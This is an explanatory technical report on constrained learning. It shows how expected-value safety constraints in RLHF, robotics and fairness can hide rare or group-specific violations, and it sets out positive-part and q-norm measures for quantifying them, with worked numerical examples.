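# Average and Every-Input Constraints in Machine Learning: How Averages Hide Violations and How to Measure Them

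## What it means for a learned system to meet a constraint

In machine learning, a constraint is a requirement that a trained system must satisfy, while an objective is something that training improves as far as it can. The standard way to train a model, empirical risk minimization, has only an objective. Engineers choose a loss, which measures how badly the model did on one example, and adjust the model until its average loss over the training data is low. Many applications also need constraints. A dosing algorithm should help patients while keeping toxicity under a limit, and a chatbot should be useful without giving dangerous advice. Researchers in constrained learning write the toxicity limit or the ban on dangerous advice as an inequality, separate from the objective.

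A learned system behaves differently from one input to the next, and often from one run to the next on the same input, so a designer has to decide whether a constraint applies to the average over that variation or to every case. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) includes both kinds of constraint in one training problem. One of its examples is a classifier whose output should barely change when a person's recorded gender changes. A designer can limit the average change over everybody or the change for each person. The paper links the average limit to the average causal effect of gender and the individual limit to counterfactual fairness, so the choice determines which notion of fairness the classifier has to meet.

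### The constraint function

A language model gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). π is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. To limit harmful responses, a designer first needs a numerical measure of harm.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) measures harm with a single score, and several later papers start from its setup. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's comparisons between its answers. Crowdworkers labeled a question and answer "safe" only if the combination posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked the two answers in each pair by how harmful they were. Dai and colleagues then trained a separate cost model to produce one score, c(x, y), that agrees with both the labels and the rankings.

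The safe and unsafe labels set the zero point of the scores. Rankings alone cannot set it, because adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the ranking of its responses unchanged. Dai and colleagues imagine a borderline response with a score of exactly zero. In their statistical model, c(x, y) is the log-odds that a person would judge y more harmful than that borderline response, so a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88 percent and a score of −2 to about 12 percent.

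With a threshold τ for the most harm the designer will accept, the requirement becomes

g(x, y) = c(x, y) − τ ≤ 0.

The function g is the constraint function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets τ = 0, so any response with a positive score counts as harmful. Other requirements can be rearranged into the same form. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) requires a reward r(x, y) to reach a minimum b, which gives g = b − r(x, y). *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) requires the probability of a refusal to be at least ε on a dangerous prompt, which gives g = ε − π(refusal | x). Some papers use the opposite sign and count values of zero or more as satisfactory, so comparing their numbers requires checking the convention first.

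When g is negative, the case has slack, which in this report always means unused room. A score of −2, for example, leaves 2 units to spare. When g is positive, the case is a violation of size g. In the sources, "slack variable" often means nearly the reverse. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) and *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) use it for an extra allowance that lets a case exceed its limit.

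A constraint on g limits only the score. For this reason, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses separate symbols for the true cost, which nobody observes, and the cost that a model learns from people's comparisons. If the cost model assigns a dangerous answer a cost of −2, that answer easily satisfies the constraint, however strictly the designer words the requirement.

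### What the average runs over

The most obvious source of randomness is the input. Prompts are drawn from a distribution D, which the designer partly chooses. Hounie and colleagues use two distributions, one of unsafe prompts and one of safe prompts. They require a high probability of refusal on the first and a low probability on the second, so that the model does not learn to refuse every prompt.

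A language model's output can also vary when the prompt is fixed, because the model normally samples its response. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so each prompt has a single answer. Dai and colleagues used greedy decoding for the plots that compare their models' costs. Those plots therefore show the spread across prompts, but not the spread a user would see by asking the same question twice.

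When a system acts on the world, the consequences of its output can also be random. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) studies an algorithm that reads a patient's measurements and picks a dose. Even for a fixed patient and dose, the resulting toxicity is partly random, and in the paper's model a larger dose increases both its average and its variability. A limit on the expected toxicity does not account for this variability.

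The task itself may also be random. In meta reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. For a robot, the tasks might differ in the friction of a surface or the position of obstacles. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measures violation by subtracting each task's limit from its expected cost and averaging the differences over all the tasks. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) instead seeks a policy that meets the constraint in every task. Within each task, however, the constraint still applies to an average over the paths the agent might take, so a policy that meets it in every task can still exceed the limit on some runs of each.

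### From the average to every case

For a single task, the two remaining sources of randomness give three main versions of the requirement. The loosest averages over inputs and outputs together:

E[g(x, y)] ≤ 0, with x drawn from D and y from π(· | x).

E stands for the expected value, or average. This is the expected constraint, and it is the form that Dai and colleagues train with. A stricter version averages over the outputs but has to hold for each input separately:

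E[g(x, y) | x] ≤ 0, for almost every x from D.

Much of the earlier work on safe bandits (algorithms that repeatedly choose an action and learn from the result) has this form, according to Dragazis and Pacchiano: the expected cost has to stay below the limit at every round. The strictest version takes no average at all:

g(x, y) ≤ 0, for almost every x from D and almost every y from π(· | x).

This is the per-instance constraint, though the terms vary between papers. Peng, Guo and colleagues call a model "expected safe" or "critically safe" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Dhillon and colleagues refer to average and uniform constraints.

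Each stricter version of the constraint implies the looser ones. If every response to a prompt scores at most zero, the average score for that prompt is also at most zero, and if this is true of every prompt, it is true of the average over prompts. The looser versions do not imply the stricter ones, because scores below zero in one place can offset a violation in another.

Several of these papers use the word "pointwise", which can be ambiguous. Hounie and colleagues impose their refusal constraint on every unsafe prompt, so it is a per-instance constraint with respect to prompts. But a probability of refusal is an average over the model's possible responses, which makes the constraint an expected one with respect to responses. With ε at 0.95, a model could comply with each dangerous request one time in twenty and still meet the constraint on all of them.

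Dai and colleagues first write the goal as c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Because guaranteeing this is not straightforward with reinforcement learning, they constrain the expected cost instead. They also add a constant d, which makes the requirement E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0. With a positive d, the average cost must be at least d below zero, and they use d to influence how often harmful responses occur. Du and colleagues make the same substitution for a similar reason. In this line of work, then, the expected constraint replaces a per-instance constraint that the researchers wanted but could not easily train for.

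### "Almost everywhere"

"Almost" has its meaning from probability theory in these definitions. A condition holds almost everywhere if the cases that break it have a total probability of zero. Suppose x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a system breaks its limit only when x is exactly 0.5. The system meets its constraint almost everywhere, because the chance of drawing exactly 0.5 is zero. If it instead breaks the limit for all x between 0.500 and 0.501, it no longer meets the constraint almost everywhere, because such inputs turn up about once in a thousand draws.

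A small problem from Boero and colleagues shows how strict this is. The goal is to bring a number θ as close to 1 as possible by minimizing (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x. Here g = θ − x, and x is again uniform between 0 and 1. Setting θ = 0.01 would break the constraint whenever x is below 0.01, which happens 1 percent of the time. Any positive θ fails in the same way, so the best choice is θ = 0, which gives an objective of 1. If the constraint only has to hold on average, θ can rise to 0.5, because the average of θ − x is θ − 0.5. The objective then falls to 0.25, but half of all inputs break the original limit.

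When the possible cases are separate items that each have positive probability, as in a finite list of test prompts, "almost every" means "every". The last step of a standard language model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every text is a possible response. Read literally, the per-instance constraint then requires g ≤ 0 for every text, and a single harmful one violates it. Only a decoding rule that cuts off improbable tokens, or a filter outside the model, can rule out any text. Peng and colleagues call the search for a critically safe model "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", and it does seem impossible for a model that samples from its full distribution.

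"Almost everywhere" also depends on the distribution D. A type of prompt that has zero probability under D is exempt from the constraint, even if real users send it every day.

### Multipliers and the Lagrangian

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, small steps that lower a single number. To train one under a constraint, researchers usually fold the constraint into that number with a weight. If f(θ) is the loss to minimize and θ now stands for the model's adjustable parameters, the Lagrangian for an expected constraint is

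L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ · E[g(x, y)], with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the multiplier. Training lowers L by changing θ and raises it by changing λ, usually in alternation. While the average of g is above zero, the multiplier grows and the constraint counts for more in the next step. When the average is below zero, the multiplier shrinks. If it reaches zero, the constraint has no influence until the average rises above zero again. If no model can satisfy the constraint, the multiplier grows without limit, which Ramirez and colleagues warn can make training unstable.

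In Safe RLHF, the loss is the negative of a helpfulness reward r, so training with a multiplier amounts to maximizing r − λc. At λ = 2, reducing harm by one point is worth as much as increasing helpfulness by two points.

The multiplier that training should settle on is the rate at which the objective would improve if the designer loosened the limit slightly. In the small problem above, with the average constraint, the Lagrangian is (θ − 1)² + λ(θ − 0.5). Its slope in θ is 2(θ − 1) + λ, which is zero at θ = 0.5 when λ = 1. Loosening the limit by 0.01 lets θ rise to 0.51, and the objective drops from 0.25 to about 0.24, an improvement of roughly 1 per unit of loosening.

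A per-instance constraint needs more than one weight because each case has its own inequality. The multiplier becomes a function λ(x, y), and the last term of the Lagrangian becomes E[λ(x, y) · g(x, y)]. In practice, this requires storing one number for each training example. In the small problem, the weights add up to 2, and Boero and colleagues find that all of this weight is at x = 0, the input that restricts θ the most. A single multiplier gives every case the same weight λ, including the cases that have slack.

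### A running example

The calculations that follow use one set of invented scores. A language model receives one of 100 equally likely prompts and has one fixed answer to each, so only the choice of prompt is random. The scores are in arbitrary units, with the threshold already subtracted.

| Number of prompts | Constraint function g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −2 | meets the requirement, slack of 2 |
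| 9 | 3 | violation of 3 |
| 1 | 40 | violation of 40 |

Later steps will compute averages, violation rates and other measures from these hundred scores.

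## Finding where an average can hide violations

The hundred scores in the running example average −1.13, so the model comfortably meets the expected constraint. But ten of its answers break the limit, one of them by 40 units.

To see how this can happen, separate each score into a violation and slack. The positive part [g]+ keeps a positive score and replaces a negative one with zero. The same operation on −g gives the slack. Every score equals its violation minus its slack, and the same is true of the averages:

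E[g] = E[[g]+] − E[[−g]+].

In the example, the average violation is (9 × 3 + 40)/100 = 0.67 and the average slack is (90 × 2)/100 = 1.80. The difference is −1.13. The average violation is itself a product of how often the model breaks the limit and by how much:

E[[g]+] = P(g > 0) · E[g | g > 0].

Here the product is 0.10 × 6.7 = 0.67. The subtraction in the first formula causes compensation, where slack in some cases cancels violations in others. The multiplication in the second causes dilution, where a severe violation adds little to the average because it is rare.

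| Number of prompts | g | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −2 | −1.80 |
| 9 | 3 | +0.27 |
| 1 | 40 | +0.40 |
| All 100 | | −1.13 |

### Compensation

The expected constraint only requires that total violation not exceed total slack. The ninety harmless answers have 180 units of slack in total, and the violations add up to 67. The worst answer's violation could therefore rise from 40 to 153 before the average reached zero.

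The model can also improve its average without fixing any violations. If the ninety harmless answers moved from −2 to −3, the average would fall to −2.03 and all ten violations would remain. Because a single multiplier weights every case equally, training favors whichever reduction lowers helpfulness the least. Researchers who train language models call this "safety compensation". Agents can similarly offset violations in some episodes with slack from others.

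How much an average can hide depends heavily on the scale of the scores. On the log-odds scale of Safe RLHF, a score of −5 means about a 0.7 percent chance that a person would judge the response worse than borderline, and −10 means about 0.005 percent. Few users would notice the difference, but lowering a score from −5 to −10 creates five units of slack. That is enough to cancel a response with a score of 5, which people would judge worse than borderline more than 99 percent of the time.

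Compensation also makes the result depend on the mix of prompts. The ten problem prompts make up 10 percent of traffic in the example. If their share increased to 23 percent, the average would rise just above zero and the same model would fail. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) describes a real evaluation with this weakness. Language models predicted people's decisions during dialogues with an AI agent, and better predictions for people who acted consistently with their statements offset worse predictions for those who didn't. Positive and negative biases for different personas also nearly canceled out. A different mix of people could have changed the overall score even if the models' performance within each group had stayed the same.

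### Dilution

Even if we average only the positive parts, so that slack can't offset violations, the average can nearly hide a large but rare violation. In the running example, this average is 0.67, of which the prompt with a violation of 40 contributes 0.40. If that prompt turned up once in ten thousand draws, it would contribute only 0.004.

Dilution also affects systems whose costs are never negative. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studies simulated robots for which each unsafe event adds to the cost of an episode (one attempt of up to 1,000 steps). The average cost per episode must not exceed 25. In the paper's illustration, 90 episodes have zero cost and 10 have a cost of 100 each, so the average is 10 and the policy meets the limit.

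An episode with zero cost is 25 below the limit, so it can still offset violations in other episodes. But no episode can offset more than 25, which restricts how often large violations can occur. By Markov's inequality, if the average meets the limit, at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most 2.5 percent can have a cost of 1,000 or more. No such bound exists for scores that can be arbitrarily low. The bound also does little to restrict small violations. If 96 percent of episodes had a cost of 26 and the rest had zero cost, the average would be 24.96, which is still within the limit.

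Tetteh and Fleming also ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and compared the average cost over all episodes with the average over the ten episodes with the highest cost. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, policies trained with an algorithm called CPO averaged 19 over all episodes and 139 over the worst ten. On PointPush1, policies trained with a multiplier averaged 8 over all episodes and 76 over the worst ten. Those ten episodes account for 7.6 of the 8, so the other ninety had almost no cost.

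The average did reveal some unsafe policies. On PointGoal1, the three algorithms that did best at the task had average costs of 47 to 52, which is over the limit. CPO's average cost was within the limit, but it earned about a ninth of their reward. A robot can have a low average cost because it barely attempts its task, and its worst episodes can still be far over the limit.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same problem applies to language models. The expected cost in Safe RLHF, they say, is a single statistic of the cost distribution and doesn't guarantee anything about rare, severe outcomes such as a leak of private data. They instead compare the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model.

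### Two constraints that never hold together

A system can meet each of several requirements on average without meeting all of them on any single input. Boero and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid average constraints. Suppose a medical assistant receives half its questions from patients and half from doctors. One constraint limits dangerous advice and the other limits disclosure of private records.

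| | Dangerous advice | Private records | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Doctors' questions | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Average | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both constraints have an average of −1 and pass, yet every answer breaks one of them.

Adding constraints can make the problem harder to see. Suppose there are ten constraints and ten equally common kinds of question, and each kind breaks a different constraint by 1 and has slack of 3 on the other nine. The average for every constraint is (1 − 27)/10 = −2.6, further below zero than before. Each constraint fails on only 10 percent of questions, so a list of ten violation rates would look tolerable even though every question breaks one constraint.

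The last column of the table suggests taking the largest constraint value for each input before averaging. This makes sense only if the constraints share a scale. If they do not, the designer can count the inputs that break at least one constraint, which here is all of them.

### A model that mixes cautious and unsafe answers

When a model samples its answers, safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model gives a very cautious answer with g = −4 80% of the time and an unsafe one with g = 10 the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The prompt meets even the stricter requirement that E[g | x] be at most zero for each input separately, although one in five people who send it will get the unsafe answer.

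Under an expected constraint, the best strategy can be to choose randomly between options. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver who must keep the chance of failure to 1 percent. Path A costs 20 and fails 0.5 percent of the time, while path B costs 10 and fails 1.5 percent of the time. A driver who must commit to one path has to take A. A driver who flips a fair coin has an average cost of 15 and fails exactly 1 percent of the time, which meets the limit even though half the trips take path B, which would break it by itself.

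The Lagrangian shows why training can end up with a mixture. With a multiplier of 10 per percentage point of risk, path A scores 20 + 10 × (0.5 − 1) = 15 and path B scores 10 + 10 × (1.5 − 1) = 15. A smaller multiplier favors B and a larger one favors A. At 10, the coin flip scores the same as either path, but no multiplier makes it the only best choice. Ono and colleagues prove that the saving from the best mixture equals the duality gap, the difference between the cost of the best single plan and the best value the multiplier method reaches. Here it is 20 − 15 = 5. They also prove that a problem with K constraints never needs a mixture of more than K + 1 plans.

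The coin flip meets the limit for an operator who counts failures over thousands of trips, because 1 percent of trips fail, as required. But a passenger who relies on every trip staying within the limit would be wrong on about half of them.

Language models sometimes refuse a harmful request on one run and answer it on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). Another model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of prompts. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones.

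Some of this variation is probably noise. Even with greedy decoding, the label changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts, which Larsen attributes to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent labeling. Among topics, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same treatment. These are small models, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

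### Failure within one group

Violations may also affect the same people every time. Suppose 5 percent of users belong to a group for whom every answer has g = 4, while everyone else gets answers with g = −1. The overall average is 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.75. The overall violation rate is 5 percent, but within the group it is 100 percent.

A small group is especially exposed because its violations count for little in the average and other users' slack can offset them. If everyone else has slack of 1, a group that makes up 5 percent of users can have an average violation of up to 19 without breaking the average constraint. For a group of 1 percent, the figure is 99.

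Such groups can form by language. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, reports that a model rated 90 percent safe in English may comply with 45 to 65 percent of harmful requests in those languages. If 5 percent of harmful requests came in these languages and the model complied with 55 percent of them, its overall compliance rate would be about 12 percent. Its rate in English alone would be 10 percent, and few people would investigate a two-point difference.

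The gap can be smaller. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. The West African languages have little training data, which may explain much of the difference. Either way, an overall score cannot show whether a particular group is safe.

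### Losses that should fall at every layer

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes its input in a series of layers. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, train transformers in which each layer should bring the model closer to the right answer. They use the same small classifier to read a prediction from every layer, which gives a loss f_l after layer l. The constraint is

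E[f_l] ≤ (1 − α) · E[f_(l−1)] for every layer l.

In one experiment, a 24-layer RoBERTa model classified film reviews as positive or negative. With α = 0.2, each layer had to cut the average loss by at least 20 percent. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues then computed the ratio f_l / f_(l−1) for individual test reviews. The mean ratio was 0.87 and the median was 0.82. The loss did not fall on 29.2 percent of steps, where a step is one layer applied to one review.

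Even 70.8 percent overstates how often individual reviews met the target of a 20 percent reduction, because it counts any decrease. The median ratio is above 0.8, so at least half of the steps missed the target.

The mean ratio of 0.87 alone does not show that the model broke its constraint, because the constraint compares average losses. Reviews with a high loss affect those averages more, whereas the mean ratio counts every review equally. If one review's loss falls from 10 to 7 and another's rises from 1 to 1.2, the average loss falls by about 25 percent, but the mean ratio is 0.95. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint does not guarantee anything for individual reviews, and they call meeting it for each one an unsolved challenge.

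### How to check a requirement

A designer can start by writing out the requirement and listing everything it averages over, such as inputs and sampled outputs. For an agent, the list should also include steps and episodes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, notes that a limit on average cost per episode does not guarantee that each run is safe or that a condition holds at every step. Test reports can add further averages, such as one over training runs. Tetteh and Fleming trained their method five times on a simulated walking task. The worst-tenth cost averaged 10.7 over the five runs, well under the limit of 25, but one run reached 28.3.

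Two questions apply to each average on the list. Can g be negative, and if so, how much slack could one case supply? Which severe failures could be rare enough to barely change the total? The answers determine which details to log. A running average does not preserve these details, so the log needs every case's score, prompt, user group and random seed, and a separate value for each constraint.

The next step is to split the logged costs along those lines. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends reporting the worst group's result beside the average. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes a measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subject areas. In that paper, removing questions from overrepresented areas changed accuracy substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, but fairly little on BoolQ, a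 set of yes-or-no questions. If a model samples its outputs, each prompt needs repeated runs. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was near zero after a few samples per prompt and leveled off only after more.

Splitting results by group only works for groups recorded in the log. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on "hidden stratification", in which a model performs excellently overall but consistently fails on an important minority of cases. For example, a medical image classifier might miss a rare, aggressive type of cancer while its overall accuracy stays high. Nobody can split the results by cancer type if the images are labeled only "cancer".

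For this reason, the designer should also plot the full distribution of scores, which requires no group labels. In a histogram of the running example, the bar of height 1 at 40 would be barely visible beside the bar of height 90 at −2. Sorting the scores from worst to best instead puts the 40 first, followed by the nine 3s. Reading those ten prompts for what they have in common may reveal a group that the log did not record.

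## Measuring violations with the positive part and q-norms

Sorting the scores from worst to best helps someone investigate one model, but comparing two models or setting a limit before training requires a single number. The average of g is a poor choice because of compensation and dilution. Taking the positive part before averaging removes compensation, and raising violations to a power before averaging counters dilution.

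### Where to take the positive part

Two similar-looking formulas combine an average with a positive part:

[E[g]]+ and E[[g]+].

[E[g]]+ is the average of all the scores, or zero if that average is negative. The hundred scores in the running example average −1.13, so [E[g]]+ is 0. E[[g]+] is the average after each negative score is replaced with zero, which is 0.67 in this example.

A model meets the expected constraint exactly when [E[g]]+ is zero, and the per-instance constraint exactly when E[[g]+] is zero. The second holds because [g]+ is never negative, so nothing can offset a violation. If a model exceeded its limit by at least 0.01 once in a thousand cases, E[[g]+] would be at least 0.00001. Violations of any other size also make the average positive if they have any probability above zero, so an average of exactly zero allows only violations whose total probability is zero.

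The gap between the two formulas measures compensation. Since E[g] is the average violation minus the average slack, the gap equals the smaller of the two. In the running example, the average violation of 0.67 is smaller, so compensation hides all of it. If the average violation were 2.5 and the average slack 1.5, [E[g]]+ would be 1.0 and compensation would hide the other 1.5.

When a model samples its answers, a third option is to average g over the answers to each prompt, take the positive part, and then average over prompts. For the earlier model that mixes cautious and unsafe answers, averaging over the answers first gives −1.2, so the prompt counts as having no violation. Taking the positive part of g for each answer before averaging gives 2, because one answer in five has g = 10.

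In any such formula, cases can offset each other only in an average taken inside the positive part, so you can see which kinds of offsetting are possible by reading the formula from the inside out.

### Raising violations to a power

The q-norm counters dilution by giving large violations more weight:

‖[g]+‖_q = (E[[g]+^q])^(1/q).

When q = 2, each of the nine violations of 3 becomes 9, and the violation of 40 becomes 1,600. They add up to 1,681, or 16.81 per prompt, and the norm is the square root of 16.81, which is 4.1. The worst prompt accounts for 95 percent of the total before the root, compared with 60 percent when q = 1. When q = 4, it accounts for nearly all of the total, and the norm is 12.65.

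As q increases, the norm approaches the worst case of 40, but slowly when that case is rare. A violation of 40 with a probability of 1 percent contributes about 40 × 0.01^(1/q), which is still only about 25 at q = 10.

For any q of at least 1, the measures always come in the same order:

[E[g]]+ ≤ E[[g]+] ≤ (E[[g]+^q])^(1/q) ≤ worst case.

The "worst case" is the smallest number that violations exceed with probability zero. In the running example, the chain of inequalities for q = 2 and q = 4 is 0 ≤ 0.67 ≤ 4.1 ≤ 12.65 ≤ 40.

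Each step has a short proof:

- A score is never larger than its positive part, so E[g] ≤ E[[g]+]. The right side is at least zero, so the inequality still holds if we replace a negative E[g] with zero.
- For q above 1, the curve v^q bends upward, so the average of the q-th powers is at least the q-th power of the average. This is Jensen's inequality. At q = 2 the difference is just the variance of the violations, which cannot be negative. The same inequality shows that increasing q never lowers the norm.
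- Replacing every violation with the worst one can only increase the average, and the norm of a constant is the constant itself.

If one value in the chain is small, every value to its left is at least as small. Values to its right can still be large, as the running example shows, unless E[[g]+] is exactly zero. In that case, violations have probability zero, so every q-norm is also zero. The choice of q therefore matters only when some violation remains, which in practice is nearly always.

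### Averaged and summed norms

Many papers define the q-norm with a sum instead of an average. For N equally likely cases, the summed norm is N^(1/q) times the averaged one.

| q | Averaged norm | Summed norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 67 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 4 | 12.65 | 40.003 |
| Infinity | 40 | 40 |

As q increases, averaged norms grow and summed norms shrink. We can see why the summed norm shrinks by rescaling the violations so that it equals 1 at some q. No single violation can then exceed 1, so raising q lowers each violation's qth power or leaves it unchanged.

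A summed norm also depends on the size of the test. If a tester ran every prompt twice, the summed norm would rise from 67 to 134 at q = 1 and from 41 to 58 at q = 2, even though the model had not changed. The averaged norms would stay the same, so an averaged norm usually makes more sense across inputs, while a summed norm works well for a short, fixed list of constraints.

### Norms across several constraints

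With several constraints g_1 to g_m, papers often compute [E[g_i]]+ for each and then take the q-norm of the resulting vector. If the averages of two constraints exceed their limits by 0.3 and 0.4, the norm is 0.7 for q = 1 (the sum), 0.5 for q = 2 (the vector's length) and 0.4 for q = infinity (the largest entry).

This kind of norm combines the constraints after each has been averaged, when negative scores may already have offset positive ones. In the earlier medical assistant example, both constraints averaged −1, though every answer broke one of them. The positive parts of these averages are (0, 0), so the norm is zero for every q. If we take the positive part of each answer's score before averaging, we get (0.5, 0.5) instead.

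*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) uses norms across constraints in this way to bound the distance between the constraint averages of a trained model and those of an ideal solution, first with the 2-norm and then with the largest difference. The ideal solution has no average above zero, so the distance also limits how far the trained model's averages can rise above zero. Even when the distance is small, some people can still receive much worse treatment than the average.

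A test report can apply one norm across constraints and another across inputs, and the choice of norms can change which method looks better. *Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026) tests neural networks that choose generator settings for a small power grid. Each input is a pattern of electricity demand, with hundreds of constraints. For each pattern, they computed the mean and the largest violation across the constraints, in percent, and then summarized these over the test patterns. Two of the methods, Dual-P and Dual-H, compare as follows.

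| Across constraints | Across demand patterns | Dual-P | Dual-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Largest | Mean | 1.83 | 5.61 |
| Largest | 95th percentile | 5.65 | 6.03 |
| Largest | Largest | 19.94 | 6.65 |

Dual-P does better in the first three rows, but its worst violation is three times as large. The ranking changes when we take the largest violation instead of the mean across demand patterns, but not when we do so across constraints.

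We can also compute the 2-norm across patterns, because the mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. For the largest violation per pattern, the standard deviations are 2.15 for Dual-P and 0.27 for Dual-H, so the 2-norms are about 2.8 and 5.6. Dual-P still has the smaller norm at q = 2, and the ranking reverses only at some higher q. An operator who can tolerate small overloads but not a single large one should prefer Dual-H, even though Dual-P has the lower average and 2-norm.

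### From a norm to the chance of a severe violation

Suppose a designer regards any violation of at least t as severe. For a severe case, [g]+/t is at least 1, and so is its q-th power. For any other case, the q-th power is at least zero. Averaging over all cases gives

P([g]+ ≥ t) ≤ E[[g]+^q] / t^q.

At q = 1 this is Markov's inequality, which earlier limited how often the simulated robots could have very expensive episodes. In the running example, the bound gives these results:

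| t | True probability | Bound, q = 1 | Bound, q = 2 | Bound, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 1.68% | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 1% | 6.7% | 16.8% | above 100% |
| 3 | 10% | 22.3% | above 100% | above 100% |

A larger q gives a tighter bound for the most extreme violations but a useless one for moderate violations. In this example, q = 2 gives a tighter bound than q = 1 once t is above about 25.

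A designer can also use the inequality to set a limit on the q-norm. If the q-norm is at most t · δ^(1/q), the probability of a violation of t or more is at most δ. For example, to limit violations of 40 or more to one in a thousand cases, the designer can keep the average violation at or below 0.04, the 2-norm at or below 1.26, or the 4-norm at or below 7.1. Any one of these is enough, so the designer can pick whichever is easiest to train for and estimate. The bound applies to the true norm, which a finite test can only estimate.

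### A norm as the worst way to weight the cases

Multipliers and norms are closely related. Imagine an auditor who gives each case a nonnegative weight w(x, y) and tries to make the average of w · g as large as possible. With unlimited weights, the auditor could make any violation look arbitrarily bad. So we limit the weights by requiring that ‖w‖_r ≤ 1, where 1/q + 1/r = 1. The r-norm is called the dual of the q-norm. The best the auditor can do is exactly the q-norm of violations:

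‖[g]+‖_q = the largest value of E[w · g], over w ≥ 0 with ‖w‖_r ≤ 1.

To prove this, start by showing that the auditor cannot do better:

E[w · g] ≤ E[w · [g]+] ≤ ‖w‖_r · ‖[g]+‖_q ≤ ‖[g]+‖_q.

The first inequality holds because the weights are nonnegative, so replacing slack with zero cannot decrease the average. The second is Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of two dual norms. The third follows from the limit on the weights.

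The auditor can reach this value by giving each violating case the weight ([g]+ / ‖[g]+‖_q)^(q−1) and every other case a weight of zero. At q = infinity, the auditor instead puts all the weight on the worst cases. If no case quite attains the worst value, the auditor can get as close to it as desired. The running example shows how the weights change:

| q | Limit on the weights | Weight on each 3 | Weight on the 40 | E[w · g] |
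|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no weight above 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | mean square at most 1 | 0.73 | 9.76 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 4/3-norm at most 1 | 0.013 | 31.6 | 12.65 |
| Infinity | average weight at most 1 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

All ninety cases with slack get a weight of zero, so their slack cannot offset any violation. If the auditor had to give every case the same weight, the best choice would be 0 when the average of g is negative and 1 when it is positive, which gives [E[g]]+. An expected constraint, which has a single multiplier, is therefore the same problem with an auditor limited to one weight for all cases. If the weights can depend on the prompt but not on the response, and none can exceed 1, the result is the intermediate measure, which averages g over responses before taking the positive part.

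A neural network that supplies the weights (a multiplier network) can also be too simple to weight each constraint separately. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) discusses earlier work by Narasimhan and colleagues, who found that a multiplier network with too little capacity in effect enforces averages of the constraints instead of each one.

The identity also shows the effect of limiting the multipliers during training. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues cap every multiplier at γ. The largest value of the multiplier term is then γ · E[[g]+], so the cap has the same effect as a penalty on the average violation.

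### Choosing q

One practical way to choose q is to ask how much worse a violation becomes when its size doubles. If it becomes twice as bad, q should be 1. If it becomes four times as bad, q should be 2, because 2² = 4. Comparing violations of different sizes helps check the choice. With q = 1, one violation of 40 counts as much as about 13 violations of 3. With q = 2, it counts as much as about 178 of them, and with q = 4, as much as about 31,600. If the last figure seems far too high to the designer, q = 4 is too large.

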